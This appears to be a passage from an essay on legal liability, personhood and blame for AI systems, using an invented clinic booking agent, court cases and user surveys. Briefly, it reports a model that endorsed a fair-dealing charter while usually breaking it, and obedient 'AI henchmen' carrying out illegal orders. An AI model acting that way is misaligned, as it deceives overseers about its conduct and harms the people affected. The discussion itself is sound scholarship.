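| Money and property of its own | No | Yes, by making its owner pay into an account reserved for claims |
| Representatives whom a court can question and replace | No, since the manager represents the clinic | Yes, by making the owner name someone |
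| A lasting identity | Barely, since technicians can copy, update or delete it | Partly, through a registration number, but someone must decide whether an updated copy keeps it |
| The right to make contracts and to sue | No, since its bookings bind the clinic | Yes |
| Decision-makers who will suffer if it breaks the law | No, though people at the clinic may | Only by making some person or company answerable |

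The last row presents the most serious problem. Neither a company nor the software fears a fine, but a company's directors may lose their jobs and its shareholders their money, so they have reasons to keep it within the law. Granting the booking agent a bank account by law would not make it want to keep the money.

### The European Parliament's electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to propose rules on liability for robots. Its *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) lists six options for the Commission to consider. Most concern compulsory insurance and compensation funds. The last is to eventually give the most sophisticated autonomous robots a special legal status as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

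The Parliament was more cautious than this phrase suggests. It said in the same resolution that, at least for now, responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot", and that the longer someone has trained a robot, the more responsible that person should be. It also suggested defining a "smart robot" as having, among other characteristics, at least some physical form, so the clinic's software would probably not have qualified.

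List reports that supporters said the new status would let owners insure robots individually and would put robots on a par with companies, without giving them human rights. List also reports an objection from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who said that manufacturers wanted the status to avoid responsibility for their machines. List replies that making a company a legal person doesn't excuse its directors, and that the same could hold for the people behind a robot. That is true if legislators keep those people liable, but not if the law makes the robot liable instead.

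The EU never gave AI systems legal personality. In October 2020 the European Parliament itself decided, in a resolution on AI liability, that they did not need it. In 2024 the EU instead revised its rules on defective products to clearly cover software, which makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defects.

### Who pays for a precaution

An invented example shows what can go wrong when only the machine is liable. Suppose a clinic's software has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a loss of 1,000,000, perhaps by cancelling an urgent appointment. Having a nurse review the cancellations would cost 4,000 a year and reduce the chance to 0.2 per cent.

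The expected loss, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability, is 10,000 a year without the nurse and 2,000 with her. The review therefore prevents 8,000 of expected loss at a cost of 4,000. An operator who has to pay for the whole loss will hire the nurse.

Now suppose that the law makes the software a person with 50,000 of its own, and that nobody else is liable. The patient can collect no more than 50,000, however large the loss. The expected payment is 500 without the review and 100 with it, so the review saves only 400. Whoever supplied the 50,000 therefore has no financial reason to spend 4,000 on the review. If the loss occurs, the patient bears the remaining 950,000.

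In general, a precaution is worth its cost to whoever pays for the harm if

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × min(*H*, *A*) > *C*

where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the probabilities of harm without and with the precaution, *H* is the harm, *A* is the amount available to pay for it, and *C* is the cost of the precaution. Here *p*₀ − *p*₁ is 0.008, so *A* must be more than 500,000. An AI person that owned 600,000 would give its backers a reason to pay for the nurse, although a patient who suffered the full loss would still be 400,000 short.

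Compulsory insurance can solve both problems, as long as it covers the whole loss and the price depends on the risk. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, a policy would cost 10,000 without the review and 2,000 with it:

| Who is liable | Expected annual cost without the review | With the review | Saving | Worth 4,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An operator who can pay in full | 10,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | Yes |
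| Only an AI person that owns 50,000 | 500 | 100 | 400 | No |
| A fully insured operator or AI person, with a premium based on risk | 10,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | Yes |
| A fully insured operator or AI person, with the same premium for everyone | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | No |

With the flat premium, the patient gets her money but nobody hires the nurse. The insurer therefore has to find out which clinics review cancellations. The review brings a net gain of 4,000, so checking is worthwhile only if it costs less than that. Insurers may also struggle to price new software with little claims history, and one update could make last year's record useless.

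Some of the Parliament's options have the same weakness as the flat premium. It suggested that manufacturers, owners and users might get limited liability in return for contributing to a fund, and that the contribution might be a single fee paid when the robot goes on sale. Unless the fee depends on how safely they build and run the robot, it gives them no reason to take more care. The Parliament also wanted no law to restrict a victim's damages merely because a non-human agent caused the harm. But a victim with a claim for 1,000,000 against a robot that owns 50,000 can still collect only 50,000.

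Ordinary companies create the same problem. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a man hit by a taxi in New York sued the taxi's owner, who had split his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and only the minimum insurance. New York's highest court held that the complaint, as it stood, did not justify making the owner pay personally. Electronic personality could let owners split their liability in the same way, by making each copy of a program a separate legal person.

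The insurance, not the new status, protects the patient in this example, and a clinic can buy the policy as easily as an AI person could. The status might still help if several companies had built the system and the patient couldn't tell whose part had failed, because she would know whom to sue. But a law could also do that by making the operator pay her first and then recover the money from those companies.

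### List's conditions for high-stakes systems

List would let people use autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the system, or its legal representatives, could properly be held responsible for what it does. To be responsible itself, a system would have to meet roughly the conditions of understanding and control that he and Pettit set for organisations. List thinks a future machine might meet these conditions, so his main proposal is not to treat machines as if they were responsible. He also rejects calling a machine responsible merely to fill a responsibility gap. A hurricane isn't responsible for the damage it does just because nobody else is.

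If the system doesn't meet the conditions, a person or company must accept full responsibility for it before the clinic can turn it on. Whoever is responsible may need assets, a financial guarantee or insurance. List would not let anyone avoid paying by saying "the algorithm did it". Where neither arrangement is realistic, he suggests strict liability, under which the owner or operator pays for harm even if they weren't careless.

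In *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability* (2022), the philosopher Michael Da Silva argues that List's requirement that a machine be moral is too onerous when there are other ways to check its quality. He also argues that a group can take on responsibility only if there are already good reasons to hold it responsible, in which case AI needs no special rules. This second criticism is partly right. If the clinic was already responsible for the cancellations, it doesn't need an agreement to make it so. But an agreement can settle beforehand which of several companies must pay, and a regulator can check that the company has the money. Patients would benefit from that even if the underlying moral principles were not new.

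### Punishing an AI system

Criminal punishment, unlike compensation, usually requires someone to be guilty. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) ask whether courts could convict an AI system itself when it does something that would be a crime for a human, such as buying illegal drugs, and there is no identifiable human criminal behind it.

The obvious objection to punishing an AI system is that it has no guilty mind. Abbott and Sarch reply that criminal law already has two ways around this. Courts convict companies by attributing an employee's state of mind to the company, and they convict people of some minor offences, such as selling contaminated food, without proving any state of mind. Abbott and Sarch think these precedents support a coherent case for punishing AI, and that punishment might deter developers or express condemnation. But they conclude that punishing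 AI isn't justified, because it would require radical changes to the law and could have serious drawbacks. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, and wider civil liability.

Abbott and Sarch's conclusion seems right, and the comparison with companies is weaker than it looks. When a court convicts a company of fraud, it can usually point to a manager who intended to deceive. In the cases they find hardest, no such person exists, so the court would have to invent a guilty mind to attribute to the machine.

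Convicting the machine without proof of a guilty mind avoids that pretence, but someone else still bears the punishment. The clinic or the software company has to pay any fine imposed on the booking agent, and the clinic loses its software if the court orders the agent's deletion. A regulator could impose either loss without a trial of the software, by fining the company or suspending its licence.

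### Judging conduct without looking for intentions

Many legal rules depend on what someone intended. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, worry that companies could escape these rules by using software, which they think has no intentions, at least so far. To prevent this, they suggest two approaches that courts already use with people. A court can "treat you as if you had a particular intention", as when it presumes that people who injure others intended the consequences. A court can also use an objective standard and ask what a reasonable person would have done, whatever the defendant was thinking.

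Both approaches are forms of as-if treatment, but the second requires no claim about the machine's mind. Suppose the patients sue over the cancellations. Under the first approach, the court could presume that the agent intended to exclude people who need long consultations, because that was a foreseeable result of what it did. Under the second, the court would ask whether a reasonably careful clinic would let software cancel appointments without anyone checking.

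Ayres and Balkin argue that people and companies are the real parties in either case. An employer is normally liable for what an employee does at work, and they want the operator of an AI system to be liable in a similar way, so that replacing a human with a machine doesn't reduce the care owed to customers. Designers can also be liable for training a system carelessly, and companies that host a system for others must make it reasonably safe.

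Ayres and Balkin defend objective standards because tests of a speaker's state of mind protect human interests that programs lack. To win a libel case in the United States, a public figure must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded its truth. Judges chose this test because people who feared being sued over honest mistakes might stop taking part in public debate. A program has no such fear and no political freedom to lose. If a chatbot falsely accuses someone of a list of crimes, Ayres and Balkin would therefore ask whether its designers took reasonable care to prevent such errors. They compare the chatbot to a badly designed product rather than a malicious journalist.

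This is a good answer for invented crimes, but a company that is liable for false statements may still train its chatbot to avoid all criticism of powerful people, including true criticism. Ayres and Balkin reply that courts don't excuse a person's deliberate libel just because readers might want to hear it. Courts treat carelessness differently, though, and excuse some honest mistakes partly because readers have an interest in true criticism. How much criticism chatbots would avoid depends on what courts count as reasonable care.

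The presumed intention also matters little in Ayres and Balkin's detailed examples. For both libel and copyright, they end up asking whether people designed and used the system reasonably. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) give the idea of an AI system's intention a larger role. They suggest factors for deciding when courts should treat a system's conduct as intentional under a particular legal rule. They agree that courts can get the practical benefits of personhood by attributing the system's conduct to people, without making the system a person.

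### Air Canada's chatbot

Canada's Civil Resolution Tribunal dealt with a version of this question in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother's death. According to the chatbot on the airline's website, customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduced fare within a week. The airline refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's message had linked to a page with the correct policy.

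Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from one of its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot". The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, interpreted this as suggesting, in effect, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which was his phrase rather than the airline's. He called the suggestion "a remarkable submission" and answered that the chatbot was just part of the website and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

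Rivers then found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

Rivers didn't need a theory of what the chatbot knew or meant to decide the case. This is close to what Ayres and Balkin recommend, although a small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts. Even if Rivers had accepted that the chatbot was a separate person, the airline would probably still have been liable. It would normally have been liable if a human employee had given Moffatt the same wrong advice, even though employees are persons. A company benefits from a machine's personhood only if the law also stops treating the machine as the company's representative.

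### Duties without rights

Liability may not deter governments much, because they are often immune from lawsuits. If an official tells human staff to break into a critic's email, some may refuse, but an AI agent trained only to obey would do it. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) call such systems "AI henchmen" in *Law-Following AI*. They want legislators to impose legal duties directly on AI agents and to require developers to build agents that comply with those duties, especially for government work.

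O'Keefe and colleagues introduce a new category, the legal actor. Something is a legal actor if the law recognises some actions as its own and gives it duties, whether or not it has rights. They argue that the law can separate rights from duties, since it already protects young children and people in comas while expecting little of them. An AI agent could have duties without rights. They acknowledge that enslaved people were the one historical example of this, and reject slavery as a model. They also concede that people may come to want rights for AI agents once those agents are important enough.

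O'Keefe and colleagues defend imposing legal duties on AI agents against the objection that such agents are only tools, like knives. If a knife could perceive that someone was about to commit murder with it and could retract its blade, they argue, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. They add that many legally relevant mental states are partly patterns of behaviour. Intending something, for example, is largely a disposition to do what brings it about and avoid what prevents it. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) imagines a company whose founder hands its operations to AI agents, and argues that the agents' actions will either comply with the law or break it, whatever legal category the agents belong to.

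The knife example supports a duty on the manufacturer at least as well as one on the knife. If a cutler could make knives that retract, we could require him to do so and fine him if he didn't. O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to have such a duty too, and say that giving duties to the agents does not excuse anyone else. The agents' own duties then serve mainly as a standard. A court can ask whether the system did something that would have been illegal for a human in its place, and engineers don't have to list every forbidden act beforehand. This resembles using an imaginary clerk to judge the booking agent, except that legislators and judges have already written down most of what the clerk may not do.

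Developers may not be able to meet the standard. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) objects that a system trained by deep learning isn't code in the usual sense, and that nobody can reduce its behaviour to fixed rules. A system might also cite the right statute in court and still not follow it, just as the model with the charter of fair dealing kept endorsing the charter while usually breaking it.

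If the proposals applied to the clinic, they would differ as follows:

| Proposal | What a court would treat as true | Who would bear the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic personality | The agent is a person that owes the patients money | Its fund or insurer, and then the patients if the money runs out |
| List | The agent is responsible, if it really is a moral agent, and otherwise its representative is | The agent's assets or insurance, or the representative |
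| Criminal punishment, which Abbott and Sarch reject | The agent committed a crime | Its owner, with nothing for the patients unless the court orders it |
| Ayres and Balkin | The agent intended the foreseeable results, or fell below a reasonable standard | The clinic, the software company or both |
| O'Keefe and colleagues | The agent had legal duties and broke them | The developer or user who failed to make sure that it obeyed the law |

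### US laws against AI personhood

Several American states have ruled out AI personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Idaho enacted such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. In March 2026 the Oklahoma House of Representatives passed a bill, which LexBlog identifies as HB 3546, by 94 votes to 2. By September, legislators in 12 states had introduced similar bills since 2022, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026).

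Sources disagree on whether Tennessee has enacted its bill excluding AI from legal personhood. AI Law Wiki's *News-Tennessee-AI-Bills-Signed-April-2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed the bill, SB 837, in April, but at the end of June The Regulatory Review still listed Tennessee among the states with pending bills, along with Ohio, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri.

Some of these bills do much more than others. Missouri's *HB 2286* would only stop government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, rivers, plants, animals and the weather. Missouri's *HB 1769* would also declare AI systems non-sentient for all purposes under state law and bar them from marrying. Ohio's *H. B. No. 469*, as introduced, would likewise declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from personhood. Wisconsin's AB 959 would have gone further and barred AI systems from holding any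 legal rights or responsibilities.

All the bills would rule out electronic persons. A ban on personhood alone would still allow O'Keefe and colleagues' legal actors, which have duties without being persons, but a ban on legal responsibilities would not. Under either ban, a court could still hold an operator to an objective standard, as Ayres and Balkin want.

Supporters of the bans worry that companies would use AI personhood to avoid liability, a concern that Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* attributes to lawmakers and legal experts. Given the liability calculation, this worry is reasonable. But it doesn't justify declaring that AI systems lack sentience, because a legislature can keep operators liable whether or not the systems are sentient. The Regulatory Review objects that such laws close the question permanently while research on AI minds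 continues, though "permanently" is too strong because a later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute.

Under Fuller's definition, legislators who sincerely believe that AI systems feel nothing are not using a fiction when they declare this in a statute. But if researchers found good evidence that some system did feel pain, judges would still have to treat it as non-sentient until the legislature changed the law. The declaration would then have become a legal fiction, although nobody had intended it as one.

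A ban on AI persons also does not prevent the simplest way of avoiding liability. An operator in any of these states can register an ordinary company, give it the booking software and 50,000, and have it sign the contract with the clinic. The company is already a legal person, so unless the law requires it to have more money or insurance, it has no more reason to pay for the nurse than the AI person had.

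## Whether users keep the pretence apart from belief

The judges who placed Minorca in a London parish were in no danger of believing it, because everyone in court knew that the statement was false. The clinic's receptionist has less to remind her that the booking agent's guilt is a pretence. She deals with the agent every day, often alone, and its developers made it behave like a friendly colleague. Pretending that it is guilty does her no harm as long as she can stop, but nobody can tell from the chat log whether she still can.

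### Playful and literal attribution

In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin distinguishes two ways of attributing a mind to something. A film-goer who says that the villain wants revenge is speaking playfully (Shevlin calls this "ironic"). A man who says that his dog is anxious about the thunder means it literally and would stand by it on reflection. Shevlin allows for cases in between. He expects that many people with AI companions are at least partly playing, and that some couldn't say how seriously they mean it.

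What people type doesn't settle the matter. The University of Montreal's *Intelligent, but not conscious* gives two reasons for thanking ChatGPT that involve neither play nor belief. One is ordinary good manners, and the other is a wish to be on the safe side in case machines turn out to be conscious and take revenge on rude people. A remark about what a machine knows can have even more behind it. Suppose that five members of staff all say, "The agent knew those patients were ill":

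| What the speaker thinks | What would make her wrong |
|---|---|
| It literally knew | The software has no knowledge |
| Nothing knew, but the program had loaded the diagnoses | The program never opened the files |
| In our story, the clerk knew | The staff's rule is that he never looked |
| I can't say whether it knows things, but assuming so helps me predict it | Nothing, though her predictions may fail |
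| I have never thought about it | Nothing, since she has no view |

Only the first speaker thinks that the software has a mind, but all five might tick the same box on a questionnaire.

Researchers who study people and robots often say that someone can attribute thoughts to a robot without taking any view on whether it has them. This is true if attributing a thought means talking in a certain way, but not if it means believing that the robot has the thought, because people can say things non-literally but can't believe them non-literally. A study that counts ticks next to "the robot wants the apple" therefore measures how people talk. To learn what those people believe, researchers need to know what else they would say and do. Even then, the answers may vary from moment to moment, because someone may describe a robot in mental terms when it surprises her and deny that it has a mind when she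 stops to think.

Users' denials are not fully reliable either. A nervous flyer accepts that the plane is safe and boards it, but at every bump he is convinced for a second that it is falling. A user who says "I know it's only a program" may likewise be reporting what she has decided to act on rather than everything she believes.

The risks people take are better evidence of what they believe. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine announced that LaMDA, one of the company's language models, was conscious. He sought legal representation for it, and Google fired him. Shevlin counts this as a fairly clear case of literal attribution, because people rarely take such risks for a game. Most users never have to risk their job over a chatbot, though, so this test identifies only extreme cases.

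### What the surveys asked

In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, Colombatto and Fleming (2024) gave people a description of consciousness and then asked them about ChatGPT. About two thirds answered above the bottom of the scale. According to Shevlin, participants were estimating the probability that ChatGPT has conscious experiences. But in *Tool or conscious entity?*, Imprint's newspaper report on the study, Colombatto said that 67 per cent "attribute some degree of consciousness", from a little up to as much as a human has.

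One person might think there is a 5 per cent chance that ChatGPT has experiences as rich as ours, while another is certain that it has very faint ones, and these are different opinions. If the scale measured probability, the two thirds include everyone who finds the idea extremely unlikely but won't rule it out. Such a person is only being cautious and hasn't confused pretence with reality. Colombatto and Fleming concluded that most people are willing to attribute some form of felt experience to language models, which is true if "willing" includes people who think the chance is only 1 per cent. TechRadar's *Survey says most believe generative AI is conscious* went further, reporting that two thirds of the study's 300 participants "believe AI chatbots to be conscious in some form".

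The Collective Intelligence Project, or CIP, runs a much larger survey called Global Dialogues, with more than 3,000 participants in about seventy countries. Roughly a third of them gave answers that suggest they had taken a chatbot to be conscious. But descriptions of what that third reported vary, even between CIP's own article on the subject and CIP's *How the World Lives with AI*, which sums up a year of results:

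| Where the figure appears | What people reported | Share | Who could be included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombatto and Fleming | Some chance, or some degree, of experience in ChatGPT | About 67% | Someone who thinks it very unlikely |
| Global Dialogues, in Shevlin's account | Having at some point believed their chatbot to be sentient or conscious | About a third | Someone who believed it for one evening |
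| Global Dialogues, in CIP's yearly summary | Believing that their AI might be conscious | About a third | Someone who only thinks it possible |
| Global Dialogues, in CIP's article | Several impressions, including that an AI truly understood their emotions | 36.3% | Someone who felt understood and thought no more about it |

The second wording is the most relevant here. If a third of people have at some point believed that a chatbot was conscious, slipping from pretence into belief is common, assuming that they were pretending to begin with. But "at some point" also includes people who believed it briefly and then changed their minds, which shows that people can stop believing it.

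Agnew, CIP's research director, lists some behaviour that participants found convincing. Forty-nine agreed with an answer about the AI slowly changing its tone, 45 with one about it giving the feedback they expected, and 39 with one that read "When he says he understands human feelings". Shevlin reports that CIP concluded people respond more to a chatbot that adapts to them than to statements of empathy. These three counts are too close to support much of a ranking.

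Arabic-speaking participants were much more sceptical about conscious machines, and southern Europeans were more open to them. Many of the same chatbots are sold in both regions, so the products probably don't explain the difference, though how the question was translated might.

Neither survey measured whether people take a chatbot for a moral agent. A University of Waterloo press release about Colombatto and Fleming's study does relate consciousness to planning, acting intentionally and self-control, all of which responsibility requires. But people readily credit dogs with feelings without holding them responsible. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) also distinguishes crediting a system with experience, such as emotions, from crediting it with intelligence, such as reasoning and planning. A receptionist who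 thought the booking agent guilty would mainly be crediting it with intelligence. So even if a third of people think chatbots have feelings, it is possible that none of them would blame one.

### Knowledge, recklessness and blame

Stuart and Kneer's experiments come closer to moral agency because the researchers asked about the states of mind that make someone guilty. In one experiment, 513 people read about a human, a group or a robot that knowingly risked causing serious harm. They judged the act about equally wrong in each case, and attributed recklessness and blame to the robot at levels fairly similar to those for the human and the group.

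In another experiment, with 347 participants, an AI system used a new fertiliser that might poison people. Participants blamed the system more when they thought it was more reckless, and they thought it was more reckless when the researchers described its computing abilities as more advanced. So they blamed the machine for roughly the reasons they would blame a person, not just because it was nearest to the harm.

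Stuart and Kneer found that people mostly kept to "knew" when offered a more cautious phrase. This is the best evidence so far that such talk is literal, but it has two weaknesses.

The participants were reading a story. A reader can say that Sherlock Holmes really knew who the murderer was, and didn't merely "know" it, without believing that Holmes exists. Similarly, a participant may accept that the robot in the story really knew about the poison, because robots in stories often know things, and still think differently about the software on her own phone.

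People may also use "knew" as the ordinary word for something true of the program. Drivers say that the satnav knows the road is closed, and they wouldn't put the word in scare quotes if offered the choice. They mean that the closure is in its data and affects the route, not that the satnav has a mind. These drivers belong in the second row of the table of five speakers, and they are hard to distinguish in the experiment from people in the first row.

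One of Stuart and Kneer's results fits pretence better than belief. People generally blame a human more when a risk ends in disaster than when nothing happens, but participants blamed the robot less when the harm occurred. Perhaps they were willing to pretend the robot was guilty while little depended on it and stopped once someone was hurt, like Joyce's actor when he hears "Fire!". Stuart and Kneer suggest instead that people sense the danger of letting a responsible human escape blame. On either explanation, people can stop treating the machine as guilty when it matters. The result was surprising, though, and would need to be repeated with a real system and a real loss before anyone relied on it.

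### Whether the pretence is safe

Fictionalists such as Roberts and Sweeney think that people can generally distinguish the character from the machine. In the University of Exeter's account of his work, Roberts says that users enjoy their conversations with AI but, under the surface, "know that little is at stake, morally speaking".

Some users describe themselves in these terms, and Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) collect several examples in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*. Someone who talked to a chatbot that imitated a dead man knew it hadn't brought him back, and said, "I just wanted to pretend it was really him". A woman with a chatbot partner compared the relationship to reading romance novels, which people enjoy although they know the stories aren't true. Ayrin, who set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend called Leo, said she didn't believe he was real, but that his effects on her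 life were real.

These statements are better evidence than questionnaire answers because the speakers explain what they are doing. But these are the speakers we would expect to hear from, since someone who believed completely in her chatbot wouldn't describe it as a pretence. Ayrin's statement could also be like the nervous flyer's, a sincere report of what she accepts that leaves out what she feels late at night.

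Apart from his objection that the role-play view leaves out the actor, Shevlin questions how long anyone can keep up the pretence. Novels and films make it fairly easy to stay detached, but he argues that the designers of companion chatbots such as Replika often aim to wear detachment down. The products refer to themselves as "I", use emotional language and follow scripts for building a relationship. A user who wants to treat one as just a character has to keep suppressing the social reflexes it was made to trigger. He thinks the fictional reading may be too unstable to recommend to the public, even if it is coherent.

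Ordinary assistants can have the same effect. Shevlin mentions the television producer Rob Burley, who wrote about his intense friendship with "Tom", a version of Claude that claimed to be sentient and asked him to recognise it.

Voinea and colleagues explain why a chatbot is harder to leave than a novel. A novel is the same for every reader, takes up her whole attention, has chapter breaks where she can put it down, and ends. A video game responds to the player, but within rules, and it usually has breaks such as levels or loading screens. A chatbot is available at dinner and at work, remembers what its user told it last week, and appears in a window that looks like the one she uses to text her friends. It can also bring her real life into the story; they imagine one telling a user that it missed her when she didn't write yesterday. They call this "leaky" fiction and think commercial incentives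 probably explain why companies build chatbots this way.

A fictionalist can answer that a social reflex is not a belief. *Virtual and real* (2023) describes people's interactions with social robots as partly pretence and partly direct, automatic response, and suggests that both can occur in one encounter and change over time. If that is right, users don't have to suppress their automatic responses to keep the pretence apart from belief. In Walton's example, Charles's heart pounds as he watches the slime, but he knows it is on a screen and stays in his seat.

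This seems right about Charles, who has nothing to decide, but chatbot users often have to decide whether to follow a chatbot's advice, keep paying for it, or spend an evening at home with it. A reflex can change what they decide without ever becoming a belief. Shevlin's objection is therefore stronger as a claim about people's behaviour than about their beliefs.

*Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* denies that the fictional reading settles the ethical worries. It lists four dangers that critics see in chatbots that seem to care about their users: emotional dependency, exploitation, loss of autonomy and delusion. Only delusion requires a false belief. A company can exploit a lonely man, for example, by doubling the price of a chatbot companion he knows is fictional. In *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions*, the fictionalists Krueger and Roberts (2024) say that, through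 make-believe, an artificial agent can help steady, prolong or intensify a user's emotions.

Older fiction had this power too. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, there were reports of more suicides among young men, and sociologists later named the effect after the book. Its readers could know that Werther was fictional. Voinea and colleagues cite research suggesting that people absorbed in a story become less critical of the views it presents, and this doesn't require them to think the story is true.

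When Roberts says that little is at stake, he means that users don't owe the character much, so they can switch it off without wronging anyone. His critics are worried about the users. Much of the dispute therefore disappears, since one can agree with him that wiping a chatbot's memory wrongs nobody and still think that the person who wipes it may come to harm. Roberts shares some of this worry, and in the same University of Exeter account he warns that a friendly character may persuade people of things that are false or unethical.

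### Disclosure, reminders and less human design

Voinea and colleagues want companies to make the fictional frame more obvious. Their suggestions include notices that the chatbot is fictional, tools that show users how long they have spent with it, limits for children and other vulnerable users, less first-person language, and less memory and personalisation. They give reasons for these measures but did not test them, so we mostly have to judge them by other research on why people come to see minds in machines.

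The easiest remedy is a notice. The companion service Character.AI tells its users that "everything Characters say is made up". At best this corrects a false belief, so it addresses delusion but not the other three dangers. Someone who chooses to talk to a character from a television series hardly needs to be told that the character is fictional. The wording is also ambiguous, because a user could agree that everything the character says is made up and conclude that somebody inside the system is making it up.

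*Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* (2026) reports that in Colombatto and Fleming's survey, people who were more familiar with AI systems attributed more consciousness to them. This counts against the hope that the illusion will wear off as people get used to the technology. It doesn't show that using chatbots causes the belief, because people who already suspect that chatbots are conscious may talk to them more.

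Reminders during a conversation, like chapter breaks in a novel, could give the user a moment to notice that she is engaged in a pretence. It probably matters who delivers them. According to *AI models as consciousness attributors* (2026), an earlier survey found that people's impressions of consciousness depended less on how much a model seemed to know than on whether it reflected on itself and expressed emotion. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* gives "I might be wrong" as an example of a phrase that strengthens the impression. If so, a character that muses about being only a language model may seem more conscious as a result. A plain banner from the company, outside the conversation, would avoid this but would be easier to ignore.

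Making AI systems seem less human goes further than warning people about humanlike cues, because it removes the cues. Some are easy to give up, such as booking software's references to a childhood. Others are useful, such as "I might be wrong", which we want a system to output when it might be. Engineers could keep the information and drop the personal manner with something like "This answer may be inaccurate". If CIP is right that people respond most to a chatbot that adapts to them, the problem is harder, because removing the adaptation would make the chatbot worse.

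*AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which the same cue made some people see more consciousness and others see less. A flat, impersonal style could therefore reassure most users but make a few think the AI has a mind and is being kept from expressing it. A trial's average result would hide those few, who may be the people who most need help.

Companies that sell companionship have an obvious reason to resist this. The clinic doesn't, because its patients want appointments, not a friend. When its software cancels an appointment, the clinic could randomly send either "I'm so sorry, I promise I'll sort this out for you" or "The booking software cancelled your appointment. To get a new one, call this number." It could do this for a month and count how many patients in each group had a new appointment a week after the message. That would be more informative than asking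 patients whether the software is conscious, because a patient could answer no and still wait at home, relying on the promise in the message.

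## Who escapes blame when the machine is treated as the culprit

Suppose a patient relies on a message from booking software saying that her appointment will be arranged, and six weeks later she still has none. When she complains, the manager tells her that the booking agent let her down. The manager may mean this as harmless make-believe, but the explanation leaves out both the manager and the software company.

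People may also blame the receptionist, whose name was on the last email. The manager may have felt less responsible from the day she handed over the bookings, long before anyone complained.

### Agency laundering

In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham describe how people use a process to avoid answering for a decision. They compare it to money laundering, in which criminals mix illegal cash with the income of an honest business. In their main example, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject and has the power to do so, but doesn't want to face the colleagues who teach it. She appoints a committee whose members she knows agree with her, then tells the teachers that the committee made the decision.

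On their definition, a person launders her agency when five conditions hold:

1. She is morally responsible for some matter, as the manager is for who gets an appointment.
2. She makes sure that something else, such as the booking software, has a part in causing what happens.
3. She credits it, openly or by implication, with qualities such as neutrality or reliability.
4. This obscures how far she caused the result herself.
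5. She therefore fails to account properly for things she is responsible for.

Whether the clinic's manager meets these conditions depends largely on what she tells the patients. If she writes that the software allocates appointments impartially and leaves out the target she gave it, she probably meets all five. If she explains the target and why she set it, she doesn't, even if the target was foolish. Rubel and colleagues think the main wrong is that laundering stops people from asking for someone's real reasons. Laundering can therefore be wrong even when the decision was acceptable.

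Rubel and colleagues apply the definition of laundering to Facebook. In 2017 ProPublica reporters found that advertisers could use Facebook's automated system to reach users in a category called "Jew hater", and that the system suggested further categories to enlarge the audience. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, replied that the company had "never intended or anticipated" such a use. Rubel and colleagues accept this but still consider the case laundering. Facebook had chosen to save labour by letting the system run with little supervision, and blaming the algorithm didn't explain that choice.

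People can deflect blame onto a machine without treating it as a moral agent. Sandberg didn't accuse the algorithm of doing wrong, and the department head used a committee of people the same way. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo recalls a similar case from 2020, when Stanford Medical Center's first list for Covid vaccines included only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians. Its leaders apologised but blamed "very complex algorithms". A manager can deflect blame onto a neutral tool as easily as onto a careless clerk, so she could still do it easily if calling software guilty were banned.

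### Experiments on shifted blame

People might still blame a machine more readily if it seems to have a mind. Joo tested this in three studies. In the first, 180 people each read three stories based on real incidents, such as photo software labelling Black people as gorillas. They rated the AI's mind on a scale from 1 to 7 and divided 100 per cent of the responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. For each extra point on the mind scale, people gave the AI about 3.8 percentage points more of the responsibility and the company about 3 points less. The programmer's and government's shares did not fall significantly.

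This was only a correlation, so in the second study Joo varied how the AI was described. Some of the 163 participants read about Tay, an AI that had decided the order of vaccinations and was "a tall 30-year-old male" who liked hiking and Star Wars. Others read about the same system without these details. This time participants rated each party's fault on a separate scale. The personal details raised blame on the AI by about two thirds of a point out of seven, but blame on the company and the programmers did not fall.

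The third study again measured shares of responsibility, this time for an AI that had shown violent videos to a three-year-old. Some of the 101 participants were told that the AI was called Tony and liked playing the guitar. They gave the AI a larger share of responsibility, and the company a smaller one, than participants whose AI had no name. Both effects were small, and they were statistically significant only because Joo used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference in the predicted direction alone, instead of ordinary two-tailed tests.

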